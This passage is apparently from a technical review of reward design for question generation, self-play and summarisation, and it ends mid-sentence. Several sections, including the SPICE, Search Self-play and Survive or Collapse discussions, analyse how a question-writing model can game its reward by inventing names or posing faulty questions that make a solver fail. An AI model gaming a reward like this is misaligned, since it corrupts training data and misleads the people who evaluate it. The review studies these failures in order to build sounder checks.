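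The three solvers never attempt a generated question during this training. The reward model only estimates how much a new question resembles the human questions that the solvers failed.

In early experiments, training was often unstable or produced a lot of malformed output. Thorne and colleagues therefore replaced the score R of any malformed output with −|R|.

An output is malformed if it isn't a question followed by an answer in the required layout, or if the answer doesn't occur exactly once in the passage. A malformed output with a difficulty score of 1.5 gets a reward of −1.5. One with a score of −0.8 still gets −0.8, so the rule doesn't change the reward for malformed outputs that the reward model already rates as easy.

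The rule checks the answer against the source document, but not the question. "When did Mayor Ellis open the bridge?" would pass with the answer 1931, because that year occurs once in the passage. The difficulty reward doesn't check whether the passage supports the question either, so nothing in the training directly discourages an invented name.

### Harder questions, but no sounder

Thorne and colleagues generated 2,532 questions with each model. They counted a question as valid if it passed the format check and two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-pro, both accepted its answer. They then measured how often the three solvers answered the valid questions correctly:

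| Question writer | Valid questions | DeBERTa accuracy | RoBERTa accuracy | RetroReader accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, no further training | 14% | 0.644 | 0.650 | 0.629 |
| Supervised training | 49% | 0.654 | 0.653 | 0.616 |
| PPO | 54% | 0.601 | 0.606 | 0.582 |
| PPO, reward model with margin | 54% | 0.612 | 0.608 | 0.587 |
| Human (SQuAD) | – | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

All three solvers did worse after PPO. For DeBERTa and RoBERTa, the drop was at least four times the standard deviation between repeated sets of questions, so it is unlikely to be chance. But the same solvers' failures defined difficulty, so the result doesn't show that the questions would be harder for a different system or for a person.

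Valid questions rose from 49% to 54%, but the breakdown in Thorne et al. suggests that the model mostly learned the format. Thorne and colleagues took the rise as a sign that it was learning "the intrinsic properties of high-quality questions". Among the outputs that passed the format check, both judges accepted 64% before PPO and 62% after. The total rose because more outputs passed that check, about 88% compared with about 77% before. Well-formed questions that at least one judge did not accept also rose, from about 28% to 33% of all outputs.

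People also checked questions about 50 passages. Two annotators marked the answer in the passage or declared the question unanswerable, and two others reviewed the cases where the answers differed. The question and its generated answer were both valid in 52% of cases for the supervised model, and in 52% and 56% for the two PPO models. The four-point difference is two questions, so this check gives no real evidence that PPO changed validity.

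Unanswerable questions remained the main failure in all the trained models. Some questions reversed a relationship in the text. For example, a model produced "What did the Ming dynasty represent?" from a passage in which the explorer Zheng He represents the Ming dynasty. The question's content is unsupported even though it introduces no new name.

### The unnamed museum

Ghost entities appeared when a passage referred to something without naming it. From a passage about an unnamed museum, the models generated "What year did the Tate acquire the statue of St John the Baptist?" and "How many works does Rodin have in the British Museum's collection?"

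Thorne and colleagues don't print the passage, but the details match a paragraph in SQuAD's *Victoria and Albert Museum*, a set of questions on the Wikipedia article about the London museum (the V&A). The paragraph mentions more than 20 works by the French sculptor Auguste Rodin in "the museum collection", and a statue of St John the Baptist bought by public subscription in 1902, but it never names the museum. If this is the right paragraph, the generated questions are false as well as unsupported, because the V&A says it received the statue after Rodin's supporters raised the money.

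Both the supervised model and the PPO models made this mistake. The supervised model was never trained with the difficulty reward, so that reward can't have created the mistake. PPO could still have made it more or less common, but Thorne and colleagues don't give counts.

The human questions are a more likely source. Three of the five questions that people wrote about the Rodin paragraph name the V&A. *SQuAD* (2016), the paper that introduced the dataset, describes how crowdworkers worked through whole articles, so they would have known which museum it was. Naming the museum also lets a question make sense on its own. *Simple and Effective Multi-Paragraph Reading Comprehension* (2017) estimates that 67.4% of SQuAD questions make sense without their paragraph.

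A model trained on such questions could learn to name the subject in full. The crowdworkers knew the name from the article, but the model receives only the paragraph, so it has to guess any name the paragraph leaves out. The Tate and the British Museum are plausible guesses for a museum in Britain with works by Rodin. PEGASUS could similarly have learned from ELI5 to add names.

This explanation is still a guess. The V&A article belongs to a part of SQuAD that the question writer did not train on, and it isn't clear how often the training questions contain names missing from their paragraphs. A simple test would be to add the article's title to the model's input and see whether the generated questions still name the wrong museums.

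### Why the judges accepted the wrong museum

Thorne and colleagues report that questions like these consistently passed both LLM judges. The judges' instructions probably explain much of this. The judges had to decide whether the answer was a correct span of text for the question, and reject answers that were incomplete, too long or no better than another candidate. They didn't have to check whether the passage supported the question. The museum in the passage acquired the statue in 1902, so a judge could follow the instructions and still accept the Tate question. LLM judges do make mistakes, but this result doesn't show whether these two would have missed the ghost entity if their instructions had mentioned it. The 54% of questions counted as "valid" can therefore include some with ghost entities.

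Thorne and colleagues concluded more broadly that the solution "requires improvements at a foundational model level". They thought more careful instructions could fix the filter, but would bring back the problem of describing a complex task in words, which they had set out to avoid. They also considered adapting PPO to keep questions grounded in the text, but worried that this would discourage "implicit or complementary knowledge".

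A better base model might know that Rodin gave his works to the V&A and name the right museum, but the passage still wouldn't support the question. The case against a better filter is also weak. Even if difficulty is too complex to describe, the rule that a question may only name things the passage names or implies can be stated in one sentence. Even a simple program that looks up each name in the passage would have flagged both the Tate and the British Museum. It would also have flagged "V&A" in the human questions, but supplying the article's title would solve that.

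The concern about outside knowledge is more reasonable, because needing such knowledge can make questions harder. The paragraph after the one about Rodin lists sculptors in the collection, and a human-written question asks which of them was a leading member of the New Sculpture movement, which the paragraph doesn't mention. SQuAD records three answers, George Frampton twice and Agostino Carlini once, so even the annotators disagreed.

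Questions like this do more harm than good in a test of an assistant that must answer only from retrieved documents. The Tate question is worse still, because an assistant that correctly replied that the documents don't mention the Tate would be marked wrong if the expected answer were "1902".

### Difficult questions and faulty ones

A solver can fail because a question is hard or because the question is flawed. *Quoref* (2019), a reading comprehension dataset, used an AI system to attempt each question while crowdworkers were writing it, and warned the workers that if the system answered a question wrongly, this "does not necessarily mean that it is good". *Annotation Error Detection* (2022) cites a related finding that questions which weaker models answer better than stronger ones are more likely to contain annotation errors.

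Thorne and colleagues had some protection from this problem because their difficulty labels came from questions written by people. *SQuAD* reports that 2.6% of the questions in its development and test sets were marked unanswerable by at least one of the other crowdworkers who tried to answer them. Faulty questions could still be much more common among those labelled hardest. If all three solvers failed on all of that 2.6% and on 10% of the rest, about 21% of the questions with the top difficulty score would be faulty, and the reward model would learn to prefer them.

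Faulty questions could also explain part of the drop in solver accuracy. The RoBERTa and DeBERTa solvers were trained on SQuAD 2.0, so they could decline to answer. If one declined to answer the Tate question because the passage doesn't mention the Tate, the evaluation would count a sensible response as a failure and the question as difficult.

Models trained to write questions at a requested difficulty can produce unsupported content even without reinforcement learning. Leite and Lopes Cardoso (2025), in *Advancing Question Generation with Joint Narrative and Difficulty Control*, had five models answer questions about fairy tales and used their failures to label each question's difficulty. They then used supervised training to teach Flan-T5, a small language model, to write questions at a requested level. Of 100 generated question-answer pairs they checked, 14 contained hallucinated content.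 One included the question "Who appeared to the hunter at the swan?", although the passage had no hunter or swan.

Leite and Lopes Cardoso thought the likely cause was their sampling method, which lets the model choose less probable words to add variety. The requested difficulty may matter too. In a version with three difficulty levels, 55.6% of the three-word sequences in easy questions did not occur in the passage, compared with 63.9% in the hardest questions. New wording isn't necessarily unsupported, and they don't report how the 14 faulty pairs were spread across the levels. But they acknowledge that hallucinated pairs may have made the questions seem harder than they were.

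Tomikawa and Uto (2025), in *Difficulty-Controllable Multiple-Choice Question Generation Using Large Language Models and Direct Preference Optimization*, used 77 solvers to estimate the difficulty of reading questions written by English teachers. They used the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-(\theta - b))}$$

Here θ is the solver's ability and b is the question's difficulty, so a solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly. After supervised training, Thorne et al. trained Llama 3.1 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected outputs without a separate reward model. In each pair, the preferred output was a human-written question of the requested difficulty, and the rejected output was another human-written question about the same passage.

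DPO reduced the average gap between requested and estimated difficulty from 1.41 to 1.07. An LLM judge rated 76% of the questions as answerable after DPO, compared with 72% before and 91% for the human questions. A question counted as answerable only if exactly one option was correct, so some of the failures concern the multiple-choice options. The method also does little to discourage unsupported content, because teachers wrote both questions in each pair for the same passage.

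In all three projects, the difficulty labels came from a fixed set of human questions. In later self-play systems, a solver instead attempts each new question during training, so a question writer can earn the reward directly by posing a faulty question that makes the solver fail.

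## Question writers trained against a solver (SPICE and its successors, 2025–2026)

In self-play, one model both writes questions and answers them, and its success at answering each new question determines the reward for writing it. The goal is usually a better solver, so the questions are only training material and people may never read them. Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, built a system of this kind around documents. Each round works as follows:

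1. A program draws a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents, half of them mathematical.
2. The model reads the passage and writes a question with an answer taken from it. The question is either multiple choice or has a short answer, such as a number.
3. The same model, now acting as the solver, attempts the question eight times without seeing the passage.
4. A program compares each attempt with the question writer's answer. The solver earns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.
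5. The split between right and wrong attempts sets the question writer's reward, and a variant of GRPO updates the model for both roles.

Hiding the passage from the solver gives the question writer information the solver lacks. When neither has a document, both have the same information, and Liu and colleagues argue that the questions then become simpler and more repetitive.

### A reward that peaks when half the attempts succeed

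If p is the share of correct attempts, the reward for a valid question is

$$R = \exp\left(-\frac{\left(p(1-p) - 0.25\right)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of the attempts. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them are correct. With eight attempts, the rewards are:

| Correct attempts | Reward |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 or 5 | 0.99 |
| 2 or 6 | 0.82 |
| 1 or 7 | 0.37 |
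| 0 or 8 | 0.04 |
| Invalid question | −0.1 |

Unlike the 2024 difficulty reward, this one gives the question writer little incentive to produce questions the solver can't answer, since a question the solver gets wrong in all eight attempts receives a reward of only 0.04.

A question counts as valid if it is "formatted correctly and parsable", and no step compares it with the passage. Questions that the solver can only guess at also earn a fairly high reward. A solver that picks at random among four options gets two out of eight attempts right on average, and the expected reward is about 0.68.

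Suppose the passage is the sentence about the bridge in the French capital, and the model writes "In what year did Mayor Ellis open the bridge in Paris?" with the options 1831, 1913, 1931 and 2013. The solver has no knowledge of a Mayor Ellis, so it rules out the earliest and latest dates and guesses between the other two. If it answers 1931 in four of its eight attempts, the question gets the full reward of 1.00. The same question with "the mayor" instead of "Mayor Ellis" would get the same reward if the solver's attempts were split the same way, so the reward doesn't discourage the invented name.

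An invented detail could even raise the question writer's reward. A question that the solver always answers correctly earns 0.04, but if a false detail confused the solver in four of its eight attempts, the reward would rise to 1.00. The false detail could also harm the solver's training, because an attempt that correctly objected to it would earn 0.

The prompts require the question writer to quote the relevant parts of the document and to return nothing if the document doesn't yield an answer, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the quotations are real or relevant. The prompts also require every question to make sense without the document, and forbid phrases like "according to the text". These rules could encourage ghost entities when a passage doesn't name its subject, as with the museum in Thorne and colleagues' examples.

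### The alien moon

Liu and colleagues print two questions that the model wrote about the same passage at different stages of training. The passage gives the diameters of the Sun and the Moon and the distance from the Earth to the Sun, and explains that the Moon must appear the same size as the Sun in a solar eclipse. The early question was simply what the Moon's diameter is. The later one described an alien civilisation whose moon is as wide as ours, orbits at 374,000 km and exactly covers a star the size of the Sun. The solver had to work out the distance to the star.

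Neither the aliens nor the figure of 374,000 km appears in the quoted passage, but the figure can be calculated from the passage. An object 3,475 km wide looks as large as the Sun from about 373,700 km away, since 149,600,000 × 3,475 / 1,391,000 ≈ 373,700. In this respect the figure is like "Paris" in the bridge example.

By contrast, the question asks the solver to imagine the aliens, so it doesn't presuppose that they exist, and the answer follows from the numbers either way. The prompts encourage such questions by suggesting "what if" scenarios based on the document's principles. A strict check for unsupported content would reject this question even though it is sound. A usable check for self-play therefore has to distinguish what a question asks the solver to suppose from what it presents as fact.

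### The evidence that documents prevent compounding errors

Liu and colleagues state that using documents "prevents hallucination by anchoring both questions and gold answers in real-world content". Their main comparison is with R-Zero, a 2025 method in which the model writes questions without documents. R-Zero has no answer key, so it treats the solver's most common answer as correct. If the solver repeatedly makes the same mistake, training reinforces it. According to Liu and colleagues, the accuracy of these majority answers fell from 79% to 63%, and the model got worse after three or four rounds.

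Taking the answer from a document should reduce this problem, because a mistake the solver often makes doesn't automatically become the answer key. But this argument only concerns answers, and even the Ellis question has an answer straight from the passage.

The other evidence is the solver's performance on 11 benchmarks in mathematics and general reasoning. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WIST*, later ran both methods themselves as comparisons for a new system. The table gives the average scores from the original experiment and SPICE's lead over R-Zero in each set of runs:

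| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | SPICE | SPICE's lead | Lead in Li and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 35.8 | 39.5 | 44.9 | 5.4 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.0 | 46.3 | 48.7 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 25.2 | 4.9 | 2.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 32.4 | 2.5 | 0.8 |

SPICE raised the scores by 5.7 to 11.9 points and beat R-Zero every time. Its lead was much smaller in the second set of runs, perhaps partly because Li and colleagues used only the mathematical documents. In another test by Liu and colleagues, removing the documents from SPICE lowered the score of the smaller Qwen model from 43.9 to 40.7.

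These results suggest that documents help, but don't show that the benefit comes from preventing errors. Documents also supply new topics and facts, which could raise scores even if some questions contained invented details. Liu and colleagues also gave the documents to a larger question writer, Qwen3-32B, without training it. This produced a better solver than R-Zero did for two of the four starting models and a worse one for the other two, so documents alone didn't reliably improve on R-Zero.

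Liu and colleagues did not count how many questions contained unsupported content, either before or after training. They report that questions became harder during training, because a fixed copy of the solver answered 55% of the earlier questions correctly and 35% of the later ones. An increase in faulty questions could also have caused this drop.

### Medium difficulty does not guarantee quality

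A question can be poor even if the solver answers it correctly half the time. *CasePlay* (2026) examined this in medicine, using 4,281 published reports on individual patients as source documents. The researchers trained a question writer with SPICE's method and selected the questions with that success rate. A language model then scored them on a quality rubric, and 31.3% received 0.6 or less.

Filtering out the low-scoring questions improved training. The researchers trained one solver on a random selection from all the questions and another on only those that scored above 0.6. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks rose from 63.1% to 63.5% with the random selection and to 64.3% with the higher-scoring questions.

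However, the rubric covers whether a question requires several clinical clues, how much reasoning it needs and how plausible the wrong options are, not whether the patient report supports its content. According to *CasePlay*, the judge reads the question, the expected answer and the question writer's reasoning, but not the report, so it couldn't detect that a symptom in the question is missing from the report. An invented fever might improve the score by adding another clue. The 31.3% measures shallow or badly built questions, and the share with unsupported content could be higher or lower.

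The full system adds the rubric scores to a difficulty reward of 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, the same formula as in R-Zero. To make the questions cover more of each report, the model lists up to four findings before training, each with supporting evidence, and is then assigned one to write about each time. The questions eventually covered 0.42 of the source material, compared with 0.33 for SPICE, and the solver's average accuracy was 66.2%, compared with 63.7%. Assigning a documented finding could help keep a question close to the report, but the reward does not penalise details added around that finding.

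### Checks that never read the source

Li and colleagues replaced the fixed collection of documents with pages from the open web, where the text is less reliable. Their system builds a tree of topics, searches the web for the narrowest ones, and trains the question writer and solver on the pages it finds. The reward has the same shape as SPICE's.

Before the solver sees a question, a rule-based validator rejects any question-answer pair that is malformed or unverifiable. A pair is verifiable if a program can compare the solver's answer with the expected one. The validator receives the question and answer but not the web page, so it can't check whether the page supports either of them.

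The system also skips a page if every valid question about it has a variance of zero, meaning the solver got each question right on every attempt or wrong on every attempt. Li and colleagues describe such questions as too easy, too hard or unreliable. This removes some impossible questions, but it would not remove the Ellis question, because the solver got that one right on only some attempts.

The system checks for invented concepts, but only in topics. When the model proposes a new topic above the lowest level of the tree, a program searches Wikipedia and rejects the topic if no article title is similar enough. Applying the same check to names in questions would catch some ghost entities, but not those that exist in the real world. For example, the Tate has a Wikipedia article, so it would pass even when the source document is about another museum.

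### Solving as a test of correctness

Another way to check a question is to see whether a separate search can reproduce its answer. *SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) used this test to create training questions for search agents, which are models that look things up before answering. Its question writer was Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted without further training, so the results show what goes wrong without reinforcement learning.

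The model starts from a Wikipedia passage, searches for related passages and writes a question that should take a set number of searches to answer. A search agent, also based on Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tries to answer the question four times. Xu and colleagues count the question-answer pair as correct if at least one attempt reaches the expected answer.

By this standard, 71% of first drafts were correct. Gemini then compared the question writer's search records with the search agent's to classify the failures:

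| Cause of the mismatch | Share of incorrect pairs |
|---|---|
| The search agent failed to find the information | 54% |
| The search agent made another error | 20% |
| The question writer made an error | 19% |
| The question was ambiguous | 7% |

The question writer's errors included inventing steps that no retrieved text supported. Of all first drafts, 29% failed. If the question writer was at fault in 19% of those failures, its errors affected about 5.5% of all first drafts. This is a rough estimate because a model categorized the failures, and invented steps account for only part of it.

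About three-quarters of the failures came from the search agent, so this test rejects many sound questions. It can also accept bad ones. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that a single matching answer "may still admit hallucinated or incorrect content".

One of their examples shows how this could happen. It asks when Tottenham Hotspur won its first major trophy, and adds details about the club's chairman and its "original ground", nicknamed "The Lane". White Hart Lane was not Tottenham's original ground, since the club had already played at two others. A search agent can ignore this mistake, look up the club's first major trophy and return the expected date in 1901. The mistake may have come from one of the retrieved passages, which Xu and colleagues don't print. Each extra description adds a presupposition, and the solver often needs only one of the descriptions to find the answer.

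*S³-R1* (2026) has a model answer each generated question twice, once from the source material and once from documents found by a keyword search, and keeps the question only if the two answers share enough words. This removes questions that the search tool can't help with, but it can still keep a question that contains an invented name if the name doesn't affect either answer.

### Removing the check against retrieved pages

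*Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the most informative test of such a check. Its question writer receives an answer, searches for facts about it and writes a question that leads to it. The solver must then find the answer with its own searches. The question writer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, so a question that the solver answers correctly in one of five attempts earns 0.8.

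This reward is highest when the solver always fails, and Lu and colleagues recognised that the question writer could exploit it by producing incorrect questions. They therefore first test each question by giving the solver all the pages the question writer retrieved and having it answer without searching. If the solver doesn't give the expected answer, they leave the question out of training and don't penalise the question writer.

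A question could pass this test even if it made sense only alongside the retrieved pages. For example, a question writer that had retrieved biographies of five people could ask "Who is the earliest-born individual?" without saying which people it meant. Lu and colleagues made this loophole harder to exploit by mixing in pages from unrelated searches. If one of those pages describes someone born earlier, the expected answer is no longer correct.

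They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with different versions of the test. The table gives its average accuracy on three sets of general questions and four sets of multi-hop questions. The first row averages the scores they report for the untrained model:

| Version | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No test | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Retrieved pages only | 58.5 | 38.2 |
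| One unrelated page added | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Four unrelated pages added | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Seven unrelated pages added | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Self-play barely improved the solver without the test, but with it, accuracy on general questions rose by about ten points, far more than chance would explain across 1,500 questions. The multi-hop results are less consistent, and the version with seven unrelated pages did slightly worse than the version with no test.

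The experiment is strong evidence that bad questions can waste self-play training when the reward favours failure. It doesn't show how many of them contained unsupported content, because the table reports only the solver's accuracy. Many could instead have had the wrong answer or lacked necessary context.

An invented name could also pass the test and increase the reward. Given the passage about the bridge, the solver would probably answer the Ellis question with 1931. Without the passage, it might search for Mayor Ellis, find nothing and fail, and the question writer would then earn a high reward.

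### Filtering questions or improving the reward

Lu and colleagues' filter and reward were both imperfect. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) studied which matters more, using computer programs instead of documents. Their question writer produces a short Python program and an input, and the solver predicts the output. Running the program gives the correct answer, so they could vary the filter and the rewards separately.

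The filter accepts a program only if it runs successfully and gives the same output twice. Without the filter, anything with a readable format enters the training data. The solver's reward depends either on the program's real output or on how many of the solver's 16 answers agree. The question writer gets a higher reward when the solver fails, judged against either the real output or the output the question writer claims.

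Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a tiny programming language where every accepted program has exactly one output. The table gives the solver's accuracy after training, which before training was about 0.14 for Python and 0.53 for the tiny language.

| Filter | Question writer's reward uses | Solver's reward uses | Python | Tiny language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | Real output | Real output | 0.71 | 0.61 |
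| On | Real output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Real output | Real output | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Claimed output | Real output | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Real output | Agreement | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Off | Claimed output | Agreement | 0.007 | 0.18 |

The solver improved under every reward when the filter was on, but without it, accuracy in Python fell almost to zero, even when both rewards used the real output. In those runs, the training data filled up with programs whose output changed from run to run or depended on how Python displays a number, and checking against the real output helps little when a program has no single definite output.

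When the solver was rewarded for agreement, its answers became more alike without being correct. This happened faster when the question writer was checked against real outputs. Pu and colleagues suggest that this writer's programs were cleaner, which made it easier for the solver to settle on one answer.

In the tiny language, the solver stayed near its starting accuracy without the filter as long as its reward used the real output. The filter mattered less there because the language itself ruled out ambiguous programs. Pu and colleagues' claim that no reward is enough without a filter therefore holds for their Python experiments but not in general.

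They also tested an imperfect filter, using the agreement reward for the solver and claimed outputs for the question writer. When the filter let through 5% of the programs it should have rejected, accuracy hardly changed (0.674 to 0.668), but the solver's agreement had already begun to diverge from correctness. Accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A system's benchmark accuracy could therefore hold steady while its training data got worse.

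For documents, the equivalent filter would admit a question only if the source supported everything the question presupposes. No program can check this as reliably as it can run code, so a practical filter would let some bad questions through. The thresholds probably won't work for documents, because a question with an invented name often still has a definite answer, unlike a program with random output.

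SPICE also gives reason for caution in applying these results to documents. It accepts any readable question, yet its solver improved over 640 rounds of training. One likely reason is that the question writer's reward falls to 0.04 when the solver fails every attempt, whereas a reward for making the solver fail is highest for questions that nobody can answer.

### A count before and after training

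*SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring unsupported questions directly. Its question writer starts from one document and follows links between facts in other documents. It must write down this chain of evidence before turning it into a question, and the question should require the whole chain.

A frozen copy of the original model then checks whether the question is valid, whether the retrieved text supports the answer and whether the chain makes sense. If the question passes, the solver tries it eight times. The main rewards for the question writer are:

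- 0.1 if the question fails the validity check or the frozen model can answer it without searching.
- 0.2 if it passes but the solver gets all eight attempts right or all eight wrong.
- Otherwise, between 0.2 and 1, depending on how many different searches the shortest successful attempt needed. Five searches give 0.6, and ten or more give 1.

Unlike SPICE's reward, this one is lower when the check finds that a question lacks support. An unsupported question scores slightly lower than one that is too easy or too hard, and much lower than a good one. Even a score of 0.1 makes a question less likely to be generated again if others from the same starting document score higher.

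To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues generated 10,000 questions in each of three settings, using the same 1,000 starting documents. GLM-5, a model that took no part in the training, classified them:

| Question writer | Needs several documents | Needs only one lookup | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with an ordinary prompt | 24.2% | 47.1% | 28.7% |
| The same model with the evidence-chain prompt | 45.6% | 38.6% | 15.8% |
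| After self-play training, with the evidence-chain prompt | 78.6% | 15.0% | 6.4% |

A question is "invalid" if it gives away its answer or lacks support in the retrieved evidence. The prompt alone nearly halved the share of invalid questions, and training then cut the remaining share by more than half. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can reduce these faults when the reward includes a validity check. GLM-5 was not the model that checked questions during training, so the improvement is less likely to come from the question writer exploiting one judge's mistakes.

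The table doesn't give a separate figure for unsupported questions, so some of the drop could come from fewer questions giving away their answers. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the validity check. Tan and colleagues trained a version whose reward peaks when half the attempts succeed, but it kept the same checks. On a benchmark of difficult searches, its solver scored 45.2%, compared with 60.2% for the full system and 30.1% before training. They didn't report the share of invalid questions this version wrote, so the comparison doesn't show whether a reward based only on the solver's success makes unsupported questions more common.

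## Rewarding support in the source (summarisation and event extraction)

Researchers in event extraction and summarisation have tested more directly than Tan and colleagues what happens when a model is rewarded for output that the source supports. They have examined what the model leaves out as well as what it adds.

Event extraction turns a text into a structured list of events. In the sentence about the bridge in the French capital, the trigger (the word that signals an event) is "opened". Its arguments are "the mayor", "the French capital" and "1931", each with a role such as agent, place or time. Adjali, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *EAGER*, trained a language model to do this on seven datasets, mostly news, biomedical and cybersecurity texts. They used six rewards:

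| Reward | What it measures | Average F1 with this reward added to validity and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Whether a program can read the output | – |
| Accuracy | How well the triggers and arguments match the human annotation | 27.4 (validity and accuracy alone) |
| Grounding | The share of triggers and arguments that occur word for word in the text | 28.7 |
| Over-generation | Whether the output has more events and arguments than the annotation | 28.8 |
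| Coverage | Whether the output has as many events and arguments as the annotation | 28.5 |
| Span precision | How closely the wording of each argument matches the annotation | 29.0 |

All six together reached 30.8. The grounding reward is

$$R_{grd} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{triggers found in the text}}{\text{triggers in the output}} + \frac{\text{arguments found in the text}}{\text{arguments in the output}}\right)$$

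If the model lists "the mayor", "1931" and "Paris" as arguments of "opened", two of the three occur in the sentence and the reward is 0.83. Dropping "Paris" raises the reward to 1, as does keeping only "1931". "Paris" counts as invented even though the sentence implies it, and "1931" would count as supported even if the model labelled it as the place.

The coverage reward is meant to prevent such omissions. The reward is 0.67 when "1931" is the only argument. But it only counts arguments, so adding "Mayor Ellis" would raise it as much as adding "the mayor".

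### Fewer inventions and more omissions

Adjali and colleagues compared each model's errors with those of a model trained only for validity and accuracy. Adding any of the other rewards, or all of them, removed between 152 and 196 hallucinations (triggers or arguments that don't occur word for word in the text) and between 2,086 and 3,917 surplus arguments. But the models also missed between 430 and 2,422 more arguments.

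The grounding reward caused the largest rise in missing arguments, with at least 12 more for every hallucination it removed. It still improved the average F1 score because it also removed thousands of surplus arguments. With all six rewards, the number of missing arguments rose by only 956.

Hallucinations fell by similar amounts under every reward, including the coverage reward, which doesn't use the source text. The grounding check therefore can't explain the whole drop. The hallucination count uses the same word-for-word test as the grounding reward, so it isn't an independent check on that reward.

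The omissions are relative to the comparison model. With all six rewards, outputs grew longer during training, so the model didn't simply learn to list less.

### Why a reward for support favours saying less

Suppose a model could state three facts, with chances of 0.95, 0.8 and 0.6 that the source supports them. If the reward is the share of stated facts that the source supports, the expected reward is 0.95 for stating only the safest fact, 0.88 for the safest two and 0.78 for all three. If the reward requires the source to support every stated fact, and the chances are independent, the expected rewards are 0.95, 0.76 and 0.46. The model does best under either reward by stating only the safest fact, even though the source probably supports the second.

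Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, saw this happen when they rewarded long answers only for factual precision. They then used

$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,B$$

where T is the number of claims in the answer, F is the number that web searches support, and B is 1 if a language model prefers the answer to one from the original model and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are weights. The second term pays for detail, with smaller gains for each further fact.

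The third term is there because a model can also add supported facts that have nothing to do with the question. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model in an early experiment replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. With all three terms, the share of unsupported claims fell by an average of 23.1 percentage points and the answers contained 23% more supported facts. These figures measure agreement with evidence on the web, not with a supplied document.

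*SUMONE* (2026) also rewards both support and completeness, in a system that summarises an AI agent's past activity. Another model tries to reconstruct hidden parts of the record from the summary, and a judge scores how much of the reconstruction is correct and how much of the original it recovers. This reward could favour very long summaries, so the system penalises length.

### Entailment rewards in summarisation

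Summarisation researchers had already run into this trade-off. Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used a classifier that estimates whether one text entails another, meaning that the second follows from the first. They started with a supervised summariser and trained it with the reward

$$R = (1-\alpha)\log P(\text{entailed} \mid D, S) + \alpha \log \frac{P_{sup}(S \mid D)}{P_{cur}(S \mid D)}$$

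Here D is the article, S is the summary, P_sup is the probability of the summary under the supervised model and P_cur is its probability under the model in training. The second term penalises summaries that the supervised model would be unlikely to write, which keeps the model in training close to its starting point.

The first term is close to 0 when the classifier gives a summary a high entailment probability and strongly negative when that probability is low (−4.6 before weighting at a probability of 0.01). Xie and colleagues' relevance reward, by contrast, penalised bad questions only mildly.

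The experiment used XSum, where many of the human summaries contain names that the articles lack. The table gives the results for the largest model:

| Training | Entailed, according to the classifier | Supported, according to people | Salient, according to people | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 63.9% | 27.3% | 61.6% | 21.7 |
| Supervised, without summaries the classifier rejected | 74.5% | 31.3% | 61.3% | 20.7 |
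| Entailment reward, weak tie (α = 0.1) | 94.7% | 56.6% | 78.0% | 17.7 |
| Entailment reward, strong tie (α = 0.2) | 83.2% | 39.0% | 70.6% | 20.1 |

The entailment reward with the weak tie doubled the share of summaries that people considered supported. Filtering the training data with the same classifier helped much less. Summaries became 18% shorter, but people rated more of them as salient, so the missing details don't seem to have been important.

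Roit and colleagues also examined 60 summaries from the strong-tie model that had switched between unsupported and supported during training, mostly to supported. In 27, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or time. In 13, it had chosen vaguer wording, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". The smallest model did this much more, and its summaries were half as long as the human ones.

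The remaining errors are especially relevant to ghost entities. People judged 39 of 100 summaries from the weak-tie model to be unsupported, and 28 of these had a local addition, usually a name, number, place or role. One summary called Kevin O'Malley the Irish ambassador, although the article didn't mention his job. The classifier accepted most of these additions, so the reward could not discourage them.

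### Rewards for faithfulness to supplied documents

Later researchers applied similar rewards to models that answer questions from documents. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness via Synthetic Tasks*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 10,000 artificial passages with questions and short answers. Some passages contradicted well-known facts, so a model that relied on its memory would get the answer wrong.

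The model wrote a long answer and a short one. It earned one reward if the short answer was correct, and another if it could still find the correct short answer when given the long answer in place of the passage. A third reward covered formatting. For Llama-3-8B, the share of XSum summaries with no unsupported statements rose from 64.2% to 74.4%, according to a separate checking model.

Rewarding only the short answer led the model to copy fragments of the passage even when it was asked for a full response. Its average quality score on long tasks fell to 23.5, compared with 64.3 before training and 79.7 with all three rewards. The reward for long answers can also miss unsupported details, because "Mayor Ellis opened the bridge in 1931" would pass as long as the expected answer was 1931.

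Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026), in *MedAgent-R1*, measured what happens when a reward ignores support. Their medical model searches for documents, writes claims with citations and then answers a question. The full reward is

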